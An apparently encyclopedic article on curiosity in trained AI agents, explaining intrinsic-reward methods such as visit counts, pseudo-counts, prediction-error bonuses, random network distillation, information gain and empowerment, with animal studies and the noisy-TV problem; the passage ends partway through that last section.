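# Engineered curiosity and spontaneous information-seeking in trained AI agents

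## What does it mean to say that an agent is curious?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes the results. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used the word "curious" to refer to a component of an agent's training, a goal of the trained agent, and a way of behaving. Some agents explore because their designers rewarded them for encountering new things. Others, including agents built on language models, look for information without ever having been rewarded for it. Whether either kind should be called curious depends on which meaning is intended, and often on facts about the agent's internal workings that an outside observer does not have.

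Suppose an agent in a simulated building has to carry parcels from the entrance to a desk. The corridor is clear, but halfway along the agent stops at a side door, opens it, looks into the room, and then goes on to the desk. Nothing in the task seems to call for this, and at least five explanations fit. The designers may have rewarded the agent during training for reaching places it had not seen. It may want to know what is in the room. It may expect the room to hold something useful, such as a shortcut. It may have a habit of opening doors, learned in a training building where the parcels were behind them. Or, if a language model chooses the actions, the agent may be imitating a character, because the model learned from text in which inquisitive people look behind doors.

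Several of these can be true together. Rewarding an agent for seeking information during training could have made it want to know things, or only given it the habit of seeking. Researchers who study animal behaviour have the same difficulty in interpreting what they see. In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) apply four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen to curious-looking behaviour, asking what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops in the individual. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

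Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure, describes an experiment that Butler and Harlow published in 1954, in which monkeys in dimly lit quarters learned to solve puzzles to reach a door that looked out on the next room. The sight of a toy train was a strong incentive, and a bowl of fruit was a weaker one. This looks like curiosity, but Kidd and Hayden point out about experiments of this type that a monkey may assume the view will give it information it can act on, or natural selection may have given it a general policy of seeking information, and an observer cannot easily tell which.

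### The terms of reinforcement learning

We can at least know an artificial agent's history, because somebody chose its training procedure. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. For each state, the policy gives either a single action or a probability for each possible action.

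The return is the total of the rewards over time. For a task with no fixed end the total has to give less weight to later rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If a delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0, stopping to look into the side room delays the delivery and slightly lowers the parcel agent's return. If the agent looks anyway, its behavior needs an explanation.

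During training, an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine the policy. Deployment is the period afterwards, when people use the agent. In most current systems, the weights then stay fixed and no reward signal is needed. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) stress this point for language models in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*: a deployed model is a fixed function from the text so far to probabilities for the next piece of text, and only the text changes. An agent that opens a door in deployment may therefore get no reward for doing so. It opens the door because training left it with a policy that does so in such a state. Showing that an agent is after novelty therefore takes more evidence than showing that training rewarded it for novelty.

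Any learner of this kind faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploring, which means taking one that may look worse but yields information. An agent that sees only a small part of its environment will decide badly, as Amin and colleagues explain, but one that keeps gathering information gives up reward it could have had. The crudest way to explore is at random. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with some small probability ε (0.1, say) and otherwise the action that looks best. This is undirected exploration, since the random choice does not depend on what the agent has seen. Directed methods steer the agent towards rarely visited or informative states. Only directed exploration counts as information-seeking, because it responds to what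 the agent does not yet know.

### Three uses of the word

In machine learning, "curiosity" most often refers to a term in the training reward, so calling an agent "curious" usually describes how it was trained. The extrinsic reward scores the task itself. Designers compute an intrinsic reward, or bonus, from the agent's own experience, for instance from how badly it predicted what came next. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) calls intrinsic reward the approach most commonly associated with curiosity, and notes that designers either add it to the extrinsic reward or use it alone.

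The word can also refer to a goal that the trained policy represents. In this sense, the network represents knowing what is in the room, and the agent opens the door because that leads to knowing. The word can also describe behaviour without any claim about its cause, as when people call an agent curious because it opens doors.

Curiosity can be present in an agent's reward, its goals or its conduct without being present in the other two. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study bonuses that reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty about how its environment works, and prove that these shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough. Suppose the parcel agent is trained in one building with such a bonus. Early on it opens every door. By the end it knows the building, the bonus is zero, and only deliveries still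 shape the policy. In deployment it walks straight to the desk. Its reward included curiosity, but its goals and conduct need not. This outcome depends on the bonus fading, and Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus which persists can bias the trained policy away from the best solution of the task. Another example comes from the language-model work that Amayuelas and colleagues criticise. One method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, gives a model a "curiosity bonus" based on the perplexity of its response, which measures how improbable the response was under the model's own predictions. A model can earn that bonus by writing unusual answers without seeking any information.

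The best example of a goal without the behaviour again comes from monkeys. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka that Kidd and Hayden describe, monkeys chose between two gambles, each with even odds of a large or a small squirt of juice after 2.25 seconds. One gamble showed at once which squirt was coming and the other did not. The monkeys reliably chose the informative gamble, though they could do nothing with the information. Hayden and two co-workers then varied the amounts of juice and found that monkeys would give up about 25% of the value of the reward for the information. When choosing the informative gamble means giving up more juice than that, a monkey takes the other one, and those trials alone would show no sign of curiosity. The wish to know is presumably still there, but the juice outweighs it. There is also neural evidence that the goal is represented. The same experimenters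 found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that encoded both the informativeness of an option and the size of the stakes, without merging them into a single value. No engineer gave the monkeys a bonus for seeking information, but evolution may have done something similar, which is a reason for caution about the parallel with artificial agents. Still, an artificial agent with a goal of this sort would also walk past the door whenever the detour would lose it too much reward.

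Curious behaviour is the easiest part of curiosity to produce. An ε-greedy agent may open a side door because it picked that action at random, without any bonus for exploring or any represented goal of knowing. It looks less curious the longer it is watched, because it reopens rooms it has already seen as readily as new ones. The roundworm *C. elegans* is harder to classify. When placed on a fresh patch, it searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then abruptly makes long movements in a new direction. According to Kidd and Hayden, this does better in the long run than following the scent of food because it also yields information, and a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out. The search is directed and useful, but it seems a stretch to say that three neurons represent knowledge as a goal.

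Researchers disagree about what counts as curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the term for systems that predict how the environment will respond to their actions, improve those predictions from what they observe during the episode, choose actions for the improvement they expect, and keep the improvement after the observations have dropped out of the model's working text. "The category is computational, not behavioral," they write. In their example, an agent investigating a new material is curious if it runs the experiment that best decides between competing hypotheses and the result changes those hypotheses lastingly. An agent that generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order is exploring by chance. Kidd and Hayden define curiosity more broadly, as "a drive state for information", and leave the reasons for the drive open because observers often cannot tell them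 apart. For example, a child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may simply like risk.

The strict definition helps avoid crediting an agent with more than it has, but it is hard to apply to a large neural network, where the relevant computation may be hidden. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this and say the right conclusion about such systems is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them, which is a weaker claim than saying they lack it.

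### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the language engineers use for curiosity comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. In Berlyne (1970), *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, a Spanish translation of his 1966 article in *Science*, he lists novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity among the properties that trigger exploration. He called them "collative" because each depends on a comparison, either between things present together or between what is present and what came before. For Berlyne, curiosity was the discomfort of lacking information, and it drove "specific exploration", the search for that information. He distinguished this from "diversive exploration", in which a bored animal looks for stimulation from any source. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that writers treat novelty and surprise as the same thing when they are very different.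 For example, when a familiar door that has always been locked opens, it is surprising but not novel. Engineers have used both ideas, giving agents bonuses for reaching states they have seldom visited (novelty) or for outcomes they failed to predict (surprise).

### Instrumental and terminal curiosity

Berlyne also observed that animals sometimes put what they find to practical use, as when a sniffing animal comes on the trail of its prey, but very often don't use it at all, as if they sought the stimulation itself. This is close to the distinction between instrumental and terminal curiosity, which matters most for predicting an agent's behavior. Instrumental curiosity is seeking information to help reach some other goal, while terminal curiosity is seeking it as a goal in itself, even where it can serve no other goal. Paying a small sum to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding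 whether to take it is instrumental. The monkeys' choice of the informative gamble is the standard candidate for terminal curiosity. Some researchers use the word "curiosity" only for the terminal kind. Lopez Cervera, Wang and Hayden, in *Systems neuroscience of curiosity*, define it as a demand for information that has no instrumental benefit.

Instrumental and terminal curiosity should lead to different behavior once knowledge stops helping with the task. Suppose there may be a shortcut behind the side door. Looking takes the parcel agent a few extra steps once, but a shortcut would save steps on every later delivery, so an agent that cares only about deliveries may have good reason to look if it has many left. It has no reason to look on its last delivery, or if somebody gives it a complete list of the routes. Instrumental curiosity should stop in both cases. Terminal curiosity should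 continue, even at some expense to the task, because the agent still does not know what else is in the room. Pigeons can give up a lot of food for information. Kidd and Hayden cite experiments in which the birds preferred an option that gave two food pellets on average to one that gave three, as long as the poorer option came with a signal that told them whether food was coming.

People seem to have both instrumental and intrinsic curiosity. When experimenters gave them more trials in which to use what they learned, they explored more, as an instrumental account predicts. In another experiment, they preferred unfamiliar pictures to familiar ones even though novelty was irrelevant to the task. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) holds that humans find learning rewarding in itself and that curiosity is useful to them. An artificial agent could also have both kinds, so if it explores less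 when information stops being useful, that does not show that its remaining exploration is instrumental.

Terminal curiosity can also be satisfied. George Loewenstein, whose theory Kidd and Hayden summarise, compared curiosity to hunger, because a little information increases it and enough information satisfies it. An agent with a terminal goal of knowing what is in the room should stop once it has looked, but learning that the contents make no difference to the parcels should not stop it.

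Exploration that continues after it stops being useful is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent values knowledge for its own sake. Suppose an agent opens a door to check a room on its last delivery, when what it learns can no longer help with the task. It may be instrumentally curious but not know that this is its last delivery, or wrongly believe that checking rooms is useful. It may also open doors out of habit, or be a language model playing an inquisitive character.

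## How do engineered bonuses make an agent explore?

A parcel agent that begins training with random weights has no information about what earns a reward until it happens to make a delivery. Every reward before then is 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for making one action more likely than another. Researchers call a reward this rare "sparse". If the first delivery takes 20 moves, and only one of four actions is right at each move, an agent acting at random will get all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts. Most environments are easier, since several routes lead to the goal and the agent can undo a wrong turn, but the odds can still be very poor. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps, an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every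 few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million.

Designers can reward partial progress instead, for example by paying a little for every step towards the desk, but then they have to work out a new scheme for every task. An exploration bonus needs no knowledge of the task. The designers add it to the extrinsic reward at every step:

r_total = r_extrinsic + η · r_intrinsic

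The factor η (eta) sets the weight of the bonus, and Caron and colleagues note that designers can reduce it as training goes on. Suppose a delivery earns 1, a completely new room earns a bonus of 1, and η is 0.01. The agent would then have to see a hundred new rooms to earn as much as it does from one delivery. Even this small bonus matters before the agent's first delivery, because nothing else makes one action score better than another.

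### The training loop

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, divide their agent into a policy, which acts, and a reward generator, which computes the bonus. In each round of training, the policy receives the current observation and picks an action, such as opening the side door. The environment returns the next observation, a view of the room, and an extrinsic reward of 0. The reward generator computes the bonus from the action and the observations before and after it. The learning algorithm then adds the bonus to the extrinsic reward and adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with high totals become more likely. It also trains the reward generator on the same step, so the next look into this room earns a smaller bonus.

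In this design the bonus is never an input to the policy, so a deployed agent can run without the reward generator.

The learning algorithm also credits earlier actions, because it maximises the whole return and not just the next reward. If the agent earns a bonus for entering the side room, it becomes more likely to walk down the corridor towards the door. A bonus can therefore produce a long, direct trip to an unvisited place, which ε-greedy exploration almost never does.

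Each bonus is short-lived, so the policy has to learn to collect it while it lasts. Burda and colleagues describe these rewards as stepping stones to new states nearby. By the time the side room is familiar, the agent has learned to reach it, and a cupboard at the back may still earn a bonus.

### Counting visits

A count-based bonus is the simplest kind. It shrinks each time the agent returns to a state:

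r_intrinsic = β/√N

N is the number of visits to the state and β sets the size of the bonus. When β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from statistics. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent's uncertainty about the rewards and consequences of an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, much as the error of an opinion poll shrinks with the number of people asked. The bonus therefore reflects how much better an action could turn out to be than it looks so far. Strehl and Littman published an algorithm in 2008 that adds such a bonus and has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus of β/N shrinks faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit if β is 1. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks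 this fast cannot give the same kind of guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

Counting works when there are few enough states for the agent to visit each one many times. It fails on images because changing a single pixel makes a different state. Pathak and colleagues shrink each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels, but that still leaves 1,764 pixels that can change. In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road, and the cars are in different places each time the chicken reaches the far side. A person would call these crossings the same event, but each screen is a new entry in the table of counts. N is therefore almost always 0 before the visit, so nearly every screen earns the same bonus and the agent has no reason to seek out one screen over another.

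Bellemare and colleagues solve this by estimating a count from a density model. This is a model that trains on the screens the agent has met so far and gives each screen a probability, which is higher if it resembles many earlier ones. Call the probability of a screen ρ before the model trains on it, and ρ′ straight afterwards. For a familiar screen, one more example makes little difference. For a strange one, it makes a large difference relative to the tiny probability the screen had before. To turn this change into a count, Bellemare and colleagues assume that it equals the change one extra visit would make to a simple frequency:

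ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Here N̂ is the "pseudo-count" of the screen and n̂ is the pseudo-count of all screens together. Solving the two equations for N̂ gives:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

We can check the formula on a case where the true count is known. Suppose the agent has been in a state on 3 of 9 steps, and the density model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Then ρ is 3/9, and after one more visit ρ′ is 4/10. The top of the fraction is 3/9 × 6/10 = 1/5, the bottom is 4/10 − 3/9 = 1/15, and N̂ is 3, which matches the true count. The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. If a screen the agent has never seen resembles some it has, its probability might rise from 0.02 to 0.03 after the agent sees it once. N̂ is then 1.94, so the agent gets about the same bonus as for a state it has visited twice.

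Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count in Freeway with a chicken that alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames (single screen images) and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the true count. But the pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. The ratio between the two pseudo-counts also did not match the ratio between the true counts. These errors may not matter much for exploration, since the agent mainly needs a higher bonus for the rarer event.

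*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists three conditions the density model must meet in the original method: training on a screen must raise its probability, the model must use each screen exactly once and in order, and the size of its updates must shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of screens so far. These conditions are awkward to meet with a neural network, which normally trains on the same data many times.

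### Paying for prediction errors

Instead of using counts, a designer can also reward the agent when a model fails to predict what the agent will observe. Burda and colleagues trace this bonus to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber on curiosity and boredom in neural controllers. In another paper that year, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions, which is harder to compute but has advantages when the environment is partly random.

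A prediction-error bonus is based on the error of a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. When the parcel agent first opens the side door, the forward model has not been trained on any examples of the room, so its prediction is poor and the bonus is large. After the agent has looked in many times, the prediction is good and the bonus is close to zero. The size of the error replaces the 1/√N used in a count-based bonus.

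*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) was an early test of this idea with deep networks. On 14 Atari games, agents with the bonus learned significantly faster than agents that used ε-greedy exploration. In one game, the agent has to resurface at the right moment. The model was bad at predicting the effects of resurfacing, so resurfacing earned a high bonus, and the agent eventually learned when to do it. In Q*bert, however, the bonus lowered the score.

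Pathak and colleagues illustrate a problem with predicting every pixel using an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching. They sort the causes of change in an observation into three groups: (1) things the agent controls, (2) things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as another driver's vehicle, and (3) things it doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. A good bonus should not depend on the third group.

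Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this with two networks. The *inverse model* learns which features of the image matter. It turns the images before and after a step into two lists of numbers, called features, and has to guess from them which action the agent took. To tell a left turn from a step forward, the features need to include the positions of walls and doors. They don't need the leaves, which are no help in guessing the action. The *forward model* takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of this prediction:

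r_intrinsic = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

φ(s′) stands for the features of the next observation, φ̂(s′) for the prediction, and the bars with the exponent 2 for the sum of the squared differences. With two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an actual outcome of (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the bonus is 0.125. Pathak and colleagues used 288 features.

The inverse model also stops the network from turning every image into the same list of numbers. A network trained only to make its features predictable could do this, and the error would be zero everywhere, but such features would be useless for guessing actions. The drawback of the inverse model is that the features may leave out things an agent might reasonably look at. A notice on the wall of the side room may not help in guessing the agent's last action, in which case the agent may get no bonus for reading it.

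The main test was a maze in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learner with ε-greedy exploration never found it, while the same learner with the curiosity module found it in every run. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since Pathak and colleagues ran each algorithm three times. When they replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest. The benefit therefore came from what the bonus measured.

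### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues simplified prediction-error bonuses by removing the forward model. Their method, random network distillation, uses two networks that both take the current observation and turn it into a list of numbers. The designers give the *target* network random weights and never change them, so its output is meaningless but always the same for the same image. The *predictor* network trains to reproduce that output on the images the agent meets. ("Distillation" is the usual word for training one network to copy another.) The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

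r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Here f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's output is arbitrary but fixed for each image, and the predictor gets it right only for images like those it has trained on. A large error therefore indicates an unfamiliar image. Because the target's output is fixed, this method also avoids rewarding the agent for outcomes that nobody could predict, such as the result of a coin toss.

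Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether the predictor would learn to copy the target on every possible image, which would leave nothing to count as new. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on fresh examples of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples rose, so the predictor had not copied the target everywhere. In effect, the error worked as a rough visit count for images.

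To make the method work, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the sum of bonuses varies, because the size of the error differs between games and changes during training. They also give the agent separate estimates of its future extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, so that the two can be discounted differently. In their best setting, the discount factor was 0.999 for the game's points and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away then keeps about 61% of its value if it is a point and less than 1% if it is a bonus, so the agent will work towards distant points but seek only nearby novelty.

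### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Training an agent without any extrinsic reward shows what the bonus produces by itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did this in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which one agent controls both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents received a bonus for errors in predicting the features of the next observation. The researchers recorded the game scores but never used them in training.

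The curious agents still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns that are harder to predict, so the agent earned points as a side effect of seeking them. The Mario agent got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A year earlier, the curious Mario agent of Pathak and colleagues had covered just over 30% of the first level and was stopped by a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. In Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and started cycling through background colors.

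Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, because it could have spoiled this experiment. In ordinary training, the return stops when a game ends. The bonus is a squared error, which is never negative, so an agent that lives longer collects more of it, whatever the bonus measures. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent will score well without any curiosity if it gets 1 point for every step it stays alive. With the signal removed, death only moved the agent back to the start, and the bonus continued from there. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start of the game was already familiar and gave them little bonus.

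The end of the game also matters in the distillation experiments. An agent whose expected bonus stops at "game over" may avoid a risky jump towards a secret room, because dying would end its bonuses. When the bonus carried on across games, agents explored more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21 without receiving any points. Expected points, however, have to stop at the end of each game, or the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

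The scores are weaker evidence about curiosity in general than they may seem. Random play is an easy baseline to beat, yet in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse. Game designers also tend to put new sights and harder challenges where they want players to go, according to the large-scale study, so seeking novelty often earns points too. An office isn't laid out this way, and the parcel agent could spend the day exploring storerooms without delivering anything.

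### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games

Most of the best-known evidence for bonuses comes from experiments on Atari games between 2016 and 2019. These results are still useful for comparing methods, though they are dated as a record of what agents can do. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge and saw few of the 24 rooms on its first level. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent got through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

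Random network distillation did better, with far more training. Burda and colleagues trained their agent for almost two billion frames and compared it with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus. The table gives the average final scores in the six games they tried, all with sparse rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
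| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a very large difference in three of the games and little or none in the other three. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but only occasionally finished the level. Finishing requires opening two doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key can open any door once, so the player must save two keys by leaving some easy doors shut. Opening an easy door earns points at once, and the bonus for saving a key was too small to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that depend on many decisions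 over a long time.

They also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They tentatively suggest that an agent seldom gets into these situations and survives, so they stay rare in its experience and keep earning the bonus, which rewards rarity whether or not there is anything worth learning.

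These comparisons don't show how much of the progress came from the bonuses, because each new method tended to come with a better learning algorithm or more training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tried to isolate the effect of the bonuses by giving every method the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. The bonuses helped in that game, where agents with ε-greedy exploration did poorly and the others reliably reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, the oldest bonus in the test, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000.

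Bonuses did not give the same advantage in other games. In five of the six games with hard exploration, agents with bonuses did about as well as agents using ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy beat the rest by a clear margin. Taïga and colleagues also tested games where random actions find rewards easily. In those games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one, and the prediction-error methods matched ε-greedy. A bonus can lower the score in such games because it changes what the agent maximises, so the agent gives up points to collect the bonus.

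This does not quite overturn the distillation results, because Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to their final score, and trained for about a tenth as long. The comparison between PPO with and without the bonus is also fair, so we can accept that the bonus caused the gain there. In both studies, the bonus helped little in Gravitar and Solaris. In Venture, PPO without a bonus scored 0, while Rainbow did about as well with ε-greedy as with a bonus, which suggests that a better learner can sometimes replace a bonus. On this evidence, a bonus is most useful when random exploration finds almost no reward, and there is little reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

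### Rewards for information gain and for empowerment

Novelty and surprise are only indirect signs that an agent can learn something. Information gain measures the learning itself, as the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. In the notation of Caron and colleagues:

information gain = H(before) − H(after)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts that govern the environment. For example, if the side door is either always locked or never locked, and the agent thinks both equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Trying the handle once reduces this to 0, so the information gain is 1 bit. If the agent tosses a coin that it knows to be fair, the outcome is just as hard to predict, but the agent learns nothing about the coin from it, so the gain is 0.

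Information gain is closely related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a density model that averages over many candidate models, the information gain from a screen is at most 1/N̂. An agent with a pseudo-count bonus should therefore explore at least as much as one rewarded for this kind of information gain.

The exact calculation requires updating the agent's beliefs after every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. It also requires the observation, so the agent can't use it to decide where to go. Caron and colleagues instead use the expected gain, which they estimate with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the agent's experience. They take the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions. The bonus therefore goes to actions on which the models disagree. Suppose one model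 is certain that the door will open and another is certain that it will not. The average prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's entropy is 0, so the expected gain is 1 bit. If both models predict 50:50, the average entropy is also 1 bit and the expected gain is 0.

An agent can use this estimate to plan, by simulating future steps with its models and training the policy on the simulated bonuses. Caron and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car has to get out of a valley, giving each agent 20 runs of at most 1,000 steps. In the version with constant noise, an agent that planned with the information-gain bonus succeeded in 17 runs, compared with 10 when the bonus was the total unpredictability of the next observation, noise included. An agent with the information-gain bonus but no planning never succeeded. In a set of mazes, planning without the bonus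 brought little improvement, while planning with it reached the goal in far fewer steps, especially in the harder mazes. Maintaining the models and simulating the steps takes much more computing, so the method suits tasks where saving real steps is worth the extra computation.

Researchers still use the older bonuses as baselines. Caron and colleagues compared their agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and a 2016 method based on information gain, and found that planning did better than both in a chain of 50 states with the main reward at the far end. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which studies exploration in virtual zebrafish, also implements the curiosity module, with the same balance between forward and inverse models as in 2017. It compares the module with disagreement among three forward models and with a measure of learning progress.

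Empowerment is a bonus for influence over what happens next. An agent's empowerment in a given state is the greatest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about the next state:

empowerment = max I(S′; A)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, I is the mutual information between them (how much knowing one tells you about the other), and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If the parcel agent stands at a crossing where each of four actions reliably leads to a different corridor, its empowerment is 2 bits, because its choice determines which of four places it reaches. Its empowerment is 0 in a locked cupboard where every action leaves it in the same place, and also on ice so slippery that its action has no effect on which way it slides. Unlike a novelty bonus, empowerment need not fall as a place becomes familiar, so the agent's empowerment at the crossing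 is 2 bits on every visit.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared these rewards in a small grid with patches of slippery ice and lava that ends the episode. In one experiment, the agent kept a table of what each action had led to. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states over 10,000 steps, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started because it had control there and no reason to leave. Adding the two rewards gave the best balance, and the agent explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per new state.

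Mantiuk and colleagues then used an agent that learned its own description of the grid from images. The results were similar but less clear. A new problem was that the agent's description of each place kept changing slightly during training, so familiar places counted as new and the agent earned the novelty bonus without going anywhere. Information gain worked well in grids without randomness. Where walls moved at random, the agent fixated on them and seldom reached the goal, although in theory a reward for information gain should ignore noise that the agent cannot learn to predict.

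## Why does a screen of random images hold a curious agent, and what prevents it?

Suppose a television in the parcel agent's corridor shows a new random pattern at every step. An agent with a prediction-error bonus will tend to stop and watch, as it would with leaves in a breeze, because the bonus never fades. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The problem is as old as the bonus, and *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Schmidhuber's work of 1991.

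If a model predicts the value p for a quantity X that varies at random, its expected squared error has two parts:

E[(X − p)²] = (E[X] − p)² + Var(X)

E[X] is the average of X, and the variance, Var(X), is the average squared distance of X from E[X]. Learning moves p towards E[X], which removes the first part but leaves the variance unchanged. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic, and the rest is called aleatoric.

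Suppose an agent's bonus is its squared prediction error, and it is watching a single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.25 at every step for as long as it watches. In a stretch of corridor where the squared error starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the agent gets 1, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, so from the fourth visit it gets less there than from the pixel. Its total bonus from the corridor always stays below 2, an amount it gets from the pixel in eight steps.

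A small weight on the bonus limits the damage once the agent has found the task's reward. With a weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, watching the pixel forever is worth 0.01 × 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 0.25, much less than a delivery that earns a reward of 1. But before the first delivery, when the bonus is supposed to help, the television may be the best thing the agent has found.

### The television in the maze

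In the large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues first tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel.

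Burda and colleagues had already compared four ways of describing images to the forward model in other games: raw pixels, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, features from a fixed random network, and features from an inverse model. Raw pixels did badly everywhere and the compressing network was somewhat unstable, so they tested only the random and inverse-model features in the maze. They report that the television slowed learning "drastically" and plot the learning curves, but they do not quantify the delay. Some runs still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

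Features from an inverse model are meant to leave out what the agent doesn't control, but the agent does control this television. To infer that the last action was "change channel", the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed. Its features therefore probably keep some information about the picture, and the forward model can't predict which picture comes next.

### What counts as noise

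An agent can get away from a television that is always on by leaving the room, but an agent with a remote control can produce noise whenever it likes. Burda and colleagues add that partial observability, a poor learning algorithm or too simple a model can trap an agent in the same way, even if nothing in the environment is random. For example, a lift may seem to arrive at random to an agent that can't see people pressing the button on other floors. A screen that shows the digits of π in order follows a fixed rule, but a small network will not learn to predict the next digit.

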